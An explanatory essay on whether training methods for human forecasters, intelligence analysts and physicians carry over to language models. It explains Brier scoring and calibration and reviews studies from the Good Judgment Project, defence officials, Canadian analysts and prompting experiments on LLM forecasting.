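# Whether methods for training human analysts work for AI systems that forecast and assess

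## What is being transferred, and how judgment is scored

Forecasters, intelligence analysts and physicians all have to make judgments before the facts are in, and each profession teaches its newcomers ways to do it better. They learn to start from base rates (how often events of a given kind happen in comparable cases), write out rival explanations before settling on one, practise on scored questions, say how confident they really are, and invite disagreement. People now bring the same kinds of question to language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The methods taught to people may not help these models, because the methods were developed around human weaknesses, such as reluctance to drop a first idea. We can't assume that a model has those weaknesses, or that the same remedies would work on it.

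When two forecasts differ, the gap can look like a disagreement about the subject, but the forecasters may have read the question differently. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues gave nine experts a worksheet asking how much more harm ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) would do if criminals had help from AI. The item on ransom size came with two starting figures: 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave the same worksheet to two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and ran each as a panel of five experts with invented careers. The human experts started from $550,000. On each model, four of the five panelists started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000, the average when victims who pay nothing are included. The wording allowed both readings. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded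 the item to specify the ransom of those who pay, every panelist's estimate for the least capable AI came within 6% of $550,000.

The ransom estimate is an assessment, meaning a reasoned judgment about what is true or likely that may never be checked against a known answer. Intelligence estimates and diagnoses are also assessments, though a biopsy sometimes settles a diagnosis. A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen, such as a named hospital reporting a ransomware attack before 31 December, and people will later see whether it did. Lorenz and Fritz point out that any single outcome is consistent with a wide range of underlying rates, so a single attack cannot show that an estimated rate was right. Forecasts are therefore far easier to score than assessments, but much of the daily work of analysts and physicians is assessment.

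### Method, function and standard

A practice transfers if a system that uses it makes better assessments than the same system without it. This definition doesn't specify whether the method, its function or the standard has carried over.

The method being transferred is the set of instructions that human analysts are given. The ransomware panels followed the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s for pooling expert opinion. Experts make separate estimates and give reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz copied this procedure closely, using a language model in every role, including the facilitator's.

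A method's function is to correct a particular error in people, and a copy of the method can fail to serve that function in a model. A human panel is useful partly because its members know different things. Giving one model five invented careers provides much less of that variety. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the facilitator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Mixing models would therefore reproduce the function of a panel better than writing livelier biographies. The summary also made one Opus panelist's estimate worse. The estimate began at $575,000, close to what the worksheet's makers intended, and fell to $275,000 after the summary marked it as unusually high.

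The standard is the test of a good answer, and it can carry over to a machine even when no human method does. A computer that forecasts the weather by solving equations for the atmosphere works nothing like a human forecaster, but we can check both by whether it rains on about 80% of the days when they give an 80% chance of rain. Showing that the standard applies to a machine therefore does little to show whether the machine benefits from the human method.

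### Four routes into a machine

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it on a huge body of text, adjusting the parameters until it is good at predicting the next word fragment. To produce an answer, the program predicts a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The training text ends at a cutoff date, so later news has to come from outside the model.

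The easiest way to get an AI system to follow an analytic practice is to include it in the prompt, the instructions the model receives. For example, the prompt might include "begin with the base rate" or "list three explanations before choosing". This does not change the model's parameters, so the effect lasts only while the instruction remains in the text the model is processing. Many prompts also ask for a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model generates each piece of text from all the text before it, so the written steps can change the answer, but they may not show how the model actually reached it.

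Training changes a model's parameters. Developers can train the model on worked examples of good analysis, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For forecasting, the scores can come from questions whose outcomes are already known, so reinforcement learning is the closest machine equivalent to a human forecaster practicing with feedback.

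The scaffold, the program around the model, can also impose a procedure from outside. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a scaffold built by the company Cassi AI. It generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance, collects forecasts from several models, and has a further model analyse their reasoning and produce the final probability. The institute cannot statistically distinguish this system's accuracy from that of superforecasters, the people with the best tournament records, though the human forecasts it used date from 2024. A scaffold can also divide the work between models. The experiments in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) pair one model that gathers information with another that sets the probability.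 The forecasting platform Metaculus estimates that forecasting scaffolds are worth nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Finally, an analyst who works with the system can use the practice herself, with no change to the model. She might write down her own estimate before she looks at the model's, or ask the model for the best case against her view.

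Real systems mix these routes, which makes it hard to tell which one improved the forecasts. If a scaffold searches the news, prompts for base rates and averages ten answers, and its forecasts improve, the news search alone may explain the gain. Isolating the effect of a practice requires a comparison that adds it and holds everything else fixed.

### The Brier score

Any such comparison needs a measure of how good a set of forecasts is, and the usual one comes from meteorology. Meteorologists had argued for decades about how to score forecasts, partly because forecasters could score better under the existing systems by hedging, that is, by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove that incentive.

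The Brier score of a set of yes/no forecasts is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

The score squares the error because simpler rules can reward exaggeration. Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, show this with a rule that gives a forecaster who states probability p a score of p points if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. Someone who believes that snow has a 60% chance can expect 0.52 points by saying so (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.60 points by claiming certainty. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) make the same point about penalties proportional to the error, under which a forecaster always does best by saying 0% or 100%.

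With the Brier score this does not happen. Let the true chance of the event be q. With probability q it happens and the forecaster scores (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not and she scores p². Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is. Her choice of p affects only (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tries to improve his score with unjustified certainties is "fooling nobody but himself". In the snow example, where q is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, a forecast of 50% has 0.25, and a forecast of 100% has 0.40.

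Scores with this property are called strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines them as scores for which a forecaster who holds a given set of probabilities gets the best expected score only by reporting those probabilities. The forecaster does not know q, but the same algebra with her belief in place of q shows that she should expect the best score from reporting what she believes. An honest forecaster can still be badly calibrated, for example if she sincerely says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time.

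The identity also shows a weakness in the score. The expected penalty for saying 1% when the true chance is 3% is 0.0004, the same as for saying 51% when the true chance is 53%, although the first forecast understates the danger threefold. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and it penalizes the first error about sixteen times as much as the second. The choice of score therefore matters for people whose job is to warn of rare disasters.

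### Calibration and resolution

Two forecasters predict the same ten events, five of which happen. The cautious one says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The bolder one says 90% for five of the events, of which four happen, and 10% for the other five, of which one happens. In each group, four of her forecasts score 0.01 and one scores 0.81. The total is 0.85 over five events, so her Brier score is 0.17.

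The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is the score of someone who knows only the overall base rate. Here half the events happen, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. For each group of forecasts with the same stated probability, it is measured as the squared difference between the group's actual frequency and the base rate. The frequencies here are 80% and 20%, both 0.3 away from 50%, so resolution is 0.09. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and calibration error is the squared difference between them. Events given a 90% chance happened 80% of the time, and events given a 10% chance happened 20% of the time, so the error is 0.01. The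 overall score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% for all ten | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bolder | 90% for five, 10% for five | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Bolder, corrected | 80% for five, 20% for five | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but of no use to anyone who already knows the base rate. The corrected row follows an idea in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, which calculates the parts of the Brier score as differences between scores. Replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given lowers the score from 0.17 to 0.16, and this drop of 0.01 is the calibration error. The resolution is 0.09, the difference between 0.16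 and the base-rate score of 0.25.

Zhu and Ebert explain that in weather prediction, a statistician with a record of past forecasts can always correct calibration afterward, but can't add resolution this way. If a practice borrowed from analyst training improves only a model's calibration, a simple formula might do as well. Improving resolution requires more information or better use of it.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no searching allowed. Claude Opus scored 0.193 on questions settled on or after 30 June 2025, nearly all of which were settled after its training text ended. That score is uncertainty (0.215) minus resolution (0.034) plus calibration error (0.012). Perfect calibration would have lowered it only to 0.181. Most of the shortfall came from difficulty telling events that would happen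 from those that wouldn't, which is unsurprising for a system without access to the news. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and Li and colleagues accept that searching would probably change the results.

Lorenz and Fritz report a much lower Brier score, 0.129 for GPT-5.1, on whether AI agents would succeed at computer-security tasks. The lower uncertainty in their question set, 0.163, accounts for 0.052 of the 0.064 difference between the two scores, so most of the difference is not evidence that GPT-5.1 has better judgment. Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. On the same questions, a small difference can be important. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 0.02 separated the best model from the superforecasters, though newer systems have since made that report's rankings out of date.

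The split can mislead when it is based on few events. When a forecaster is right to say 90%, at least one of five such events will fail to happen about 41% of the time, so the bolder forecaster's calibration error is no evidence that she is overconfident. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by simulating perfectly calibrated panels. On two of their three benchmarks, where each success rate was based on 40 tasks, every model's calibration error was within the range that chance alone would produce. On the third, where each rate was based on 1,507 tasks, a small error remained.

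A less obvious problem arises when the questions are unrelated. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the split assumes one recurring kind of event, such as rain. In a mixed tournament, a question could just as well ask whether a minister will leave as whether she will stay, and the parts depend on that arbitrary choice. If we reverse the bolder forecaster's five 10% questions, she has said 90% ten times and been right eight times. Her score is still 0.17, but uncertainty is now 0.16, calibration error is 0.01 and resolution is zero. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the parts over many ways of labelling the outcomes.

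Published scores also come on two scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2, and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5. A large geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, added up the errors in the same way, according to Merkle and Hartman. Most work on AI forecasting uses a 0-to-1 scale, on which scores for yes/no questions are half as large. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the constant 50% forecast as 0.25. Brier's own ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the newer scale. Forecasting 30% every time, the share of occasions on which it rained, would have scored 0.42, or 0.21.

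## What training does for human forecasters, intelligence analysts and physicians

If a method does little for people, there is little reason to expect it to help an AI system. The best evidence that training improves human forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in the IARPA forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 and won every year by a wide margin. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the wins to finding talented forecasters, training them in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, gathering the best of them into elite teams, and combining forecasts with new algorithms. We can't tell from the wins alone how much the training contributed, but the team also ran experiments during the tournaments in which it randomly assigned forecasters to take a training course or not.

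### Four years of randomized training

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports the results for all four years. The volunteers came from professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs, and about two thirds had completed some graduate education. After the volunteers took ability and personality tests, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to a course or to no course. The volunteers then spent most of a year assigning probabilities to events that American intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. There were 100 to 150 questions a year, and volunteers could choose which to answer.

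The researchers designed the course to take no more than an hour. In the first year, it had two versions. One taught probabilistic reasoning: finding base rates, averaging independent estimates, using statistical models, and knowing the difference between calibration and resolution. The other taught scenario thinking and resembled the training that intelligence agencies already gave. Trainees learned to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases before settling on a range. From the second year on, the researchers combined the two versions.

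| Year | Course | Untrained: number and Brier score | Trained: number and Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilistic reasoning | 152, 0.42 | 119, 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 152, 0.42 | 113, 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 194, 0.39 | 205, 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Combined, with political content | 116, 0.34 | 97, 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Combined, with political content | 131, 0.38 | 102, 0.35 | 7% |

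These scores are on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. Because people chose their own questions, a forecaster could look skilful by picking easy ones, so Chang and colleagues also compared each score with the average on the same question, with negative numbers meaning better than average. The paper's summary table gives the trained group −0.08 on this standardized measure in year 4. The text gives −0.08 to the untrained group and −0.01 to the trained group, but it has evidently swapped the labels, because the plain Brier scores in the table also show the trained group doing better. The 7% gain therefore stands.

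A gain of this size is useful, but the two groups' scores still overlapped considerably. In year 2 the gap between them was about 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained forecaster did better than about 73% of the untrained ones in year 2 and about 61% in year 4. The later courses had better graphics, more quizzes and an extra module on politics, yet the gains were smaller. The questions and the forecasters had also changed, so we can't conclude that the additions did harm, but they brought no visible improvement.

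The design has two weaknesses. First, Chang and colleagues analysed only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, so if the course drove away some weaker forecasters, the trained group would look better than it should. Second, the untrained group took no substitute course, so some of the gain might come from feeling prepared or taking the task more seriously. Extra effort is not an obvious explanation, though, because trained and untrained people made similar numbers of forecasts, and in year 4 the trained group reported spending slightly less time on the task, 3.7 hours a week against 4.1.

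The first-year result complicates any attempt to copy the course into an AI system, because the two versions had quite different contents but produced almost the same gain. Perhaps both sets of lessons work, or perhaps both courses mainly made people more careful, since both warned against common biases. In the second case, the details of the instructions would matter less than they seem to.

### What CHAMPS KNOW contains

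By the third year the team had condensed its advice into ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six concern general reasoning and the last four concern politics. In the fourth year Chang and colleagues added check boxes to the form where trained forecasters explained their forecasts, so that they could mark which principles they had used. Chang and colleagues then calculated an average Brier score for each principle.

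| Principle | What the forecaster does | Explanations citing it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Finds similar cases and counts how often the event happened | 580 | 0.17 |
| Hunt for information | Looks for the evidence that bears on the question | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust | Updates the forecast when there is reason to | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Models | Uses mathematical or statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
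| Post-mortem | Reviews what went right or wrong afterwards | 88 | 1.04 |
| Select | Decides how much effort each question deserves | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the players | Considers who holds power and what they want | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Norms | Considers the rules and habits of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | Seeks out different political views | 531 | 0.63 |
| Wildcards | Allows for accidents and rare shocks | 400 | 0.40 |

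When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten principles together, comparison classes were the only one associated with significantly better accuracy. To judge whether a prime minister will resign this year, a forecaster using a comparison class first asks how many prime ministers in a similar position left within a year, then adjusts from there. A forecaster who starts with the news instead will find a scandal, a rebellious party and plenty of reasons to expect a resignation. Post-mortems and other perspectives were associated with worse accuracy. The researchers then removed those two and compared the remaining reasoning principles, as a group, with the remaining political ones. Citing the reasoning principles was associated with better forecasts, while citing the political principles made no detectable difference.

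These scores don't establish which principles improve forecasts. Post-mortems probably score so poorly because people write them after a forecast has gone badly. Comparison classes could likewise look more useful than they are if people tend to use them on questions where the past is a good guide. The analysis also treats every explanation as independent, although all 6,714 came from about three quarters of the 102 trained forecasters, so a few good forecasters who liked comparison classes could have produced much of the pattern. Chang and colleagues say that the principles may build on one another and that it would be going too far to dismiss the rest. To isolate the effect of comparison classes, we would need a group trained in them alone, and the study had none.

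Political knowledge was one of the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness, even though the political module had weak results. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports this finding from 743 of the project's forecasters and 199 events over two years. A reminder to think about powerful people and institutions may add little for forecasters who already know about them, and it can't give that knowledge to those who lack it.

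### Returning to the same question

Another year in the tournament did not by itself make people better forecasters. In year 2, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39. In year 3, the untrained veterans averaged 0.36, worse than the newcomers' 0.33. This may be partly because the project promoted its top 2% to a separate group of superforecasters, which took the best people out of the veteran pool.

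How often people returned to each question mattered more. Chang and colleagues call this targeted practice and measure it as the average number of forecasts a person makes per question. Trained forecasters did more of it every year, with a small gap in year 1 (1.58 against 1.35) and a large one in year 3 (4.27 against 1.90). The researchers found a significant indirect effect of training through this practice in years 1 and 3 but not in years 2 and 4, although they report support in three of the four years in their summary. Even in years 1 and 3, the effect was 0.02 on the standardized scale, out of a total benefit of roughly 0.1, so most of the benefit came from something else.

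The scoring system also rewards people for returning to update their forecasts, whether or not their judgment has improved. The tournament scored each forecast on every day a question was open, and an old forecast counted until its owner changed it. For example, two people might both start at 40% on a question that stays open for 100 days. Halfway through, news arrives that makes the event very unlikely. One person moves to 5% and the other never looks again. If the event does not happen, the person who never updated scores 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale and the person who did scores about 0.16. Their first forecasts were identical, so the gap comes entirely from reading the news and acting on it.

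People have limited attention for returning to questions they have already considered, so the habit is worth teaching. A program can reopen every question each morning on a timer. It might benefit a good deal from this, but the benefit would differ from what a person gains by practising and learning from her mistakes.

People who scored higher on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking also made more accurate forecasts. Tests of grit and open-mindedness did not predict accuracy in the four-year analysis, which seems to conflict with the finding on open-mindedness in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. After the first year, there was no sign that the course helped more able people more or less than others. The trained group was ahead at both the start and the end of each tournament year, so the benefit of one short course seems to last for months.

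### A two-minute warning

Much of the course's effect was to reduce overconfidence, and a far shorter lesson can do that too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, nearly all of them students at four defence colleges and schools. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so the officials could get immediate feedback.

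When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time (the article's introduction puts the figure at 58%). Their average Brier score was 0.280 on the 0-to-1 scale. Answering 50% to everything would have earned a better score, 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did know something about the subject, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

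They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman gave some officials a statement such as "Boko Haram has killed more civilians than ISIS" and gave others its reverse. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% in 244 of them. This supports the standard advice that analysts weigh several possibilities side by side before estimating the chance of any one.

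Friedman then tested a remedy. Before starting the survey, a random subset of officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and saw a graph of the evidence, which took them two minutes on average. Their Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, an improvement of about 6%. Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to greater caution, so the lesson barely improved their ability to tell true statements from false ones. Even after the lesson, the officials would have done better by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment didn't measure whether the caution lasted.

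Proper calibration training runs over several rounds, in which people make judgments, see how they scored, and try again. Kelly and Mandel studied working analysts in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Friedman reports that a course of six instructional videos significantly improved the analysts' accuracy.

### How accurate are real intelligence forecasts?

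Producing finished intelligence is very different from answering a survey quickly. An analyst has days or weeks, colleagues to consult, and a professional standard to meet. In the United States that standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The first version appeared in 2007, after inquiries had blamed the agencies for failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

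ICD 203 requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, consider alternative explanations and contrary information, and explain how uncertain they are. Agencies also develop their training courses from it. Reviewers rate finished reports against it, and the agencies use the ratings to improve the courses. A later amendment requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year. Many analysts also learn structured techniques such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which scores each item of evidence against each rival explanation.

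The feedback in this system consists mostly of ratings of reports. ICD 203 includes accuracy among its standards and calls for writing clear enough to be checked later, but it doesn't require agencies to count how many of their forecasts came true. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that reviewers and analysts can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. If the third assumption is wrong, annual training could raise an agency's ratings without improving its forecasts.

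Intelligence organizations seldom score their analysts' forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines an exception, a Canadian unit whose fifteen analysts of the Middle East and Africa attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in internal drafts of their reports from 2005 to 2011. A typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened. About a fifth of these forecasts couldn't be scored because they were too vague or their outcomes were too mixed. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 remained.

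The analysts did very well, with forecasts on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and a Brier score of 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale. Murphy's decomposition of that score is uncertainty of 0.240, minus resolution of 0.182, plus calibration error of 0.016. The forecasts therefore accounted for about 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, though the comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions. When Mandel and Barnes added the ambiguous cases back with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090.

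The follow-up study *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* drew 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and scored the 2,013 that could be translated from words into numbers. It again found good calibration and resolution, and no support for the idea that easy topics explained the result. An easy topic would be whether a country will start a war in the next six months, since most don't. Forecasts in the key judgments, which reports place at the front because they matter most, showed as much skill as the others.

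More surprisingly, the Canadian analysts were underconfident, especially on the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that a formula for pushing probabilities towards 0 and 100%, which turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%, would have cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They also tried a simpler version that used only the unit's own nine-point scale and turned 90% into certainty. The simpler version worked on past data, but it's a dangerous rule for anyone whose job is to warn, because it leaves no room for the rare case when the forecast is wrong. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own record before making their forecasts more extreme.

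The same caution applies to Friedman's advice that officials who think something likely should treat its chances as closer to 60% than 90%. The advice is sound for the officials in his survey, whose 90% statements were true 57% of the time. Moving to 60% would cut their expected Brier score on those statements from about 0.35 to 0.25. For the Canadian analysts it would be a mistake. If events to which they gave a 75% chance really had a 92% chance, moving to 60% would raise their expected score from about 0.10 to 0.18. No general lesson about overconfidence can serve both groups, because the officials need to be less certain and the analysts more certain. Anyone giving such a lesson to a language model would first have to know whether that model is overconfident or underconfident.

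It is not clear why the two groups differ. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. Several people also work on their reports, so a finished forecast is the product of an organization. But the Canadian results may not be typical even of intelligence agencies. Friedman describes two studies of American intelligence. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in intelligence estimates and found that they were overconfident at first but later improved. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasts and found poor calibration overall.

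The evidence from Stastny and Lehner is disputed. The reports they studied mostly expressed probabilities in words, so readers had to estimate the probability each report implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a commentary on their work, points out that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions about the events. The reports' scores may therefore reflect those opinions as much as what the reports said.

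None of these studies compared trained analysts with untrained ones. The Canadian record shows that an intelligence agency can forecast well, but not whether the cause was courses, careful recruitment, experience or review by managers.

### Physicians: bias or missing knowledge?

Physicians get poorer feedback than forecasters do. Mandel and Barnes remark that physicians may be overconfident but are unlikely to question their forecasts if their patients recover. A patient can recover after a wrong diagnosis, because many illnesses pass on their own and some treatments work for several diseases. The physician then takes the recovery as evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

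Teachers of diagnosis use several methods to improve judgment. The simplest is to teach physicians about cognitive biases, such as the tendency to stop looking once one diagnosis seems to fit. In cognitive forcing, physicians follow a rule that makes them pause at a set point and, for example, ask what else could explain the symptoms. A checklist puts such prompts in writing. Deliberate reflection is more demanding. For each possible diagnosis, physicians list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those they would expect but have not seen.

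Lessons about bias may do little on their own. Chang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research on correcting biases, judge that telling people about biases is the cheapest approach and also the least effective. People have to notice when they are likely to go wrong, a point for which the review cites Pat Croskerry, a physician who writes about diagnostic error, among others. Methods that give people a procedure to follow do better. Friedman's two-minute warning did help, but it told people which way they were likely to err and by how much, and they applied it immediately to the same kind of question. A medical student who hears a lecture on bias has no such help when she meets a confusing patient months later.

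All of these remedies assume that physicians' errors come from faulty reasoning, but critics reply that they more often come from gaps in knowledge. For example, a physician might diagnose a strained muscle in a patient whose sudden chest pain comes from a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery from the heart. A prompt to consider alternatives may save the patient if the physician knows the signs of such a tear and merely settled on a diagnosis too soon. But if she never learned the signs, her list of alternatives won't include the right diagnosis. These critics think medical schools should instead spend the time on more medicine and more cases.

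Physicians may misdiagnose a case because they lack the relevant knowledge or because they fail to use it. Reviewing past errors won't show which, because once a reviewer knows the correct diagnosis, almost any wrong one looks like a failure to keep an open mind, even if the physician knew of no other diagnosis to consider. A better test is to have physicians reconsider a case without giving them any new facts. If they often correct themselves, they had the knowledge and failed to use it; otherwise, they probably lacked it.

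The forecasting studies suggest that both sides can be right about different parts of performance. Overconfidence made the estimates of Friedman's officials less accurate than their knowledge allowed, and a warning recovered some of the lost accuracy. The senior Canadian analysts were better than the junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not, but they were no less underconfident. Experience seems to have improved their resolution without reducing their underconfidence. By analogy, a physician who is right 60% of the time when she is 90% sure needs feedback on her record, while one who can't tell two diseases apart needs to learn how they differ.

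In medicine the two problems also make each other worse. A physician who is sure of her diagnosis may not order the test that would prove her wrong, whereas a forecaster learns the outcome however confident she was. Results from forecasting tournaments therefore can't establish how well checklists or reflection work in diagnosis. They do suggest that giving a language model the same prompts can help only if the model has the relevant knowledge and tends not to use it.

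### The evidence for each practice

Some of these practices have randomized experiments behind them, while others rest on correlations or on argument.

| Practice | Human failing it is meant to correct | Strength of the evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Short course in probabilistic reasoning | Overconfidence and careless use of probability | Strong for forecasting: randomized comparisons in four years, with gains of 6–12% |
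| Scenario training | Fixing on one story about the future | Moderate: one randomized year on its own, with a gain of 11% |
| Starting from comparison classes | Ignoring how often similar events happen | Moderate: went with better accuracy, but no trial of it alone |
| Reminders about political actors and institutions | Overlooking who decides and under what rules | Weak: no detectable link with accuracy |
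| Returning to a question and updating | Leaving an old forecast in place | Moderate: explained a small part of the training gain in two of four years |
| Warning people about measured overconfidence | Excess certainty | Strong for an immediate effect, unknown afterwards; likely to harm people who are underconfident |
| Weighing several possibilities side by side | Believing whatever statement is in front of one | Indirect: Friedman measured the failing but did not test the remedy |
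| Training to written analytic standards such as ICD 203 | Hidden assumptions and neglect of alternatives | Indirect: some agencies forecast well, but the studies did not test training |
| Lessons on diagnostic bias | Stopping at the first diagnosis that fits | Doubtful: research outside medicine finds that instruction alone does least |
| Cognitive forcing, checklists and deliberate reflection | Failing to use knowledge one has | Open on the forecasting evidence; no remedy for knowledge that is missing |

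## Telling a model to use the techniques people are taught

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, put superforecasters' strategies into prompts for PaLM 2, a Google model whose training text ended in July 2022. The questions came from a prediction market inside Google, where more than 2,000 employees bet play money on whether events would happen. Pratt and colleagues left out questions about Google and set the forecasting date at 1 August 2022, so that the model and the employees had similarly recent information. With these prompts, the model did not consistently beat the employees.

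The model also tended to guess that events would not happen. This can earn a good score, because the answer to most forecasting questions is no. Suppose that 10 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09, even though she can't tell which events are more likely. Pratt and colleagues therefore also scored the events that happened and the events that didn't separately, then averaged the two results. On this measure the same forecaster gets 0.41, worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. But the measure penalizes relying on base rates, which forecasting courses teach. Someone who knows only the base rate does best on it by saying 50%, whatever the base rate is.

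### Thirty-eight prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, ran a much larger test. The team included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the Good Judgment Project. They wrote a plain prompt that asked only for a probability, and 37 variants that each added one idea. The ideas came from research on human forecasters, from psychology, and from computer scientists' work on prompts. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) answered the same 100 yes/no questions under every prompt. The outcomes became known in December 2024, after the models' training text ended.

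The table gives the plain prompt and eleven of the variants. A negative change is an improvement.

| Prompt | What it tells the model to do | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Give a probability | – | 13.4 |
| Frequency framing | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 |
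| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Premortem | Imagine that the event has happened, then that it has not, and explain each | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Multiple reference classes | Weigh the base rates of several comparison classes | −0.004 | 13.9 |
| Self-critique | Look for errors in the reasoning and correct them | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Superforecaster persona | Answer as a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 | 17.1 |
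| Overconfidence warning | Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Fermi estimate | Break the question into parts and estimate each | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it on each piece of evidence | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers and pick the most promising | +0.033 | 17.5 |

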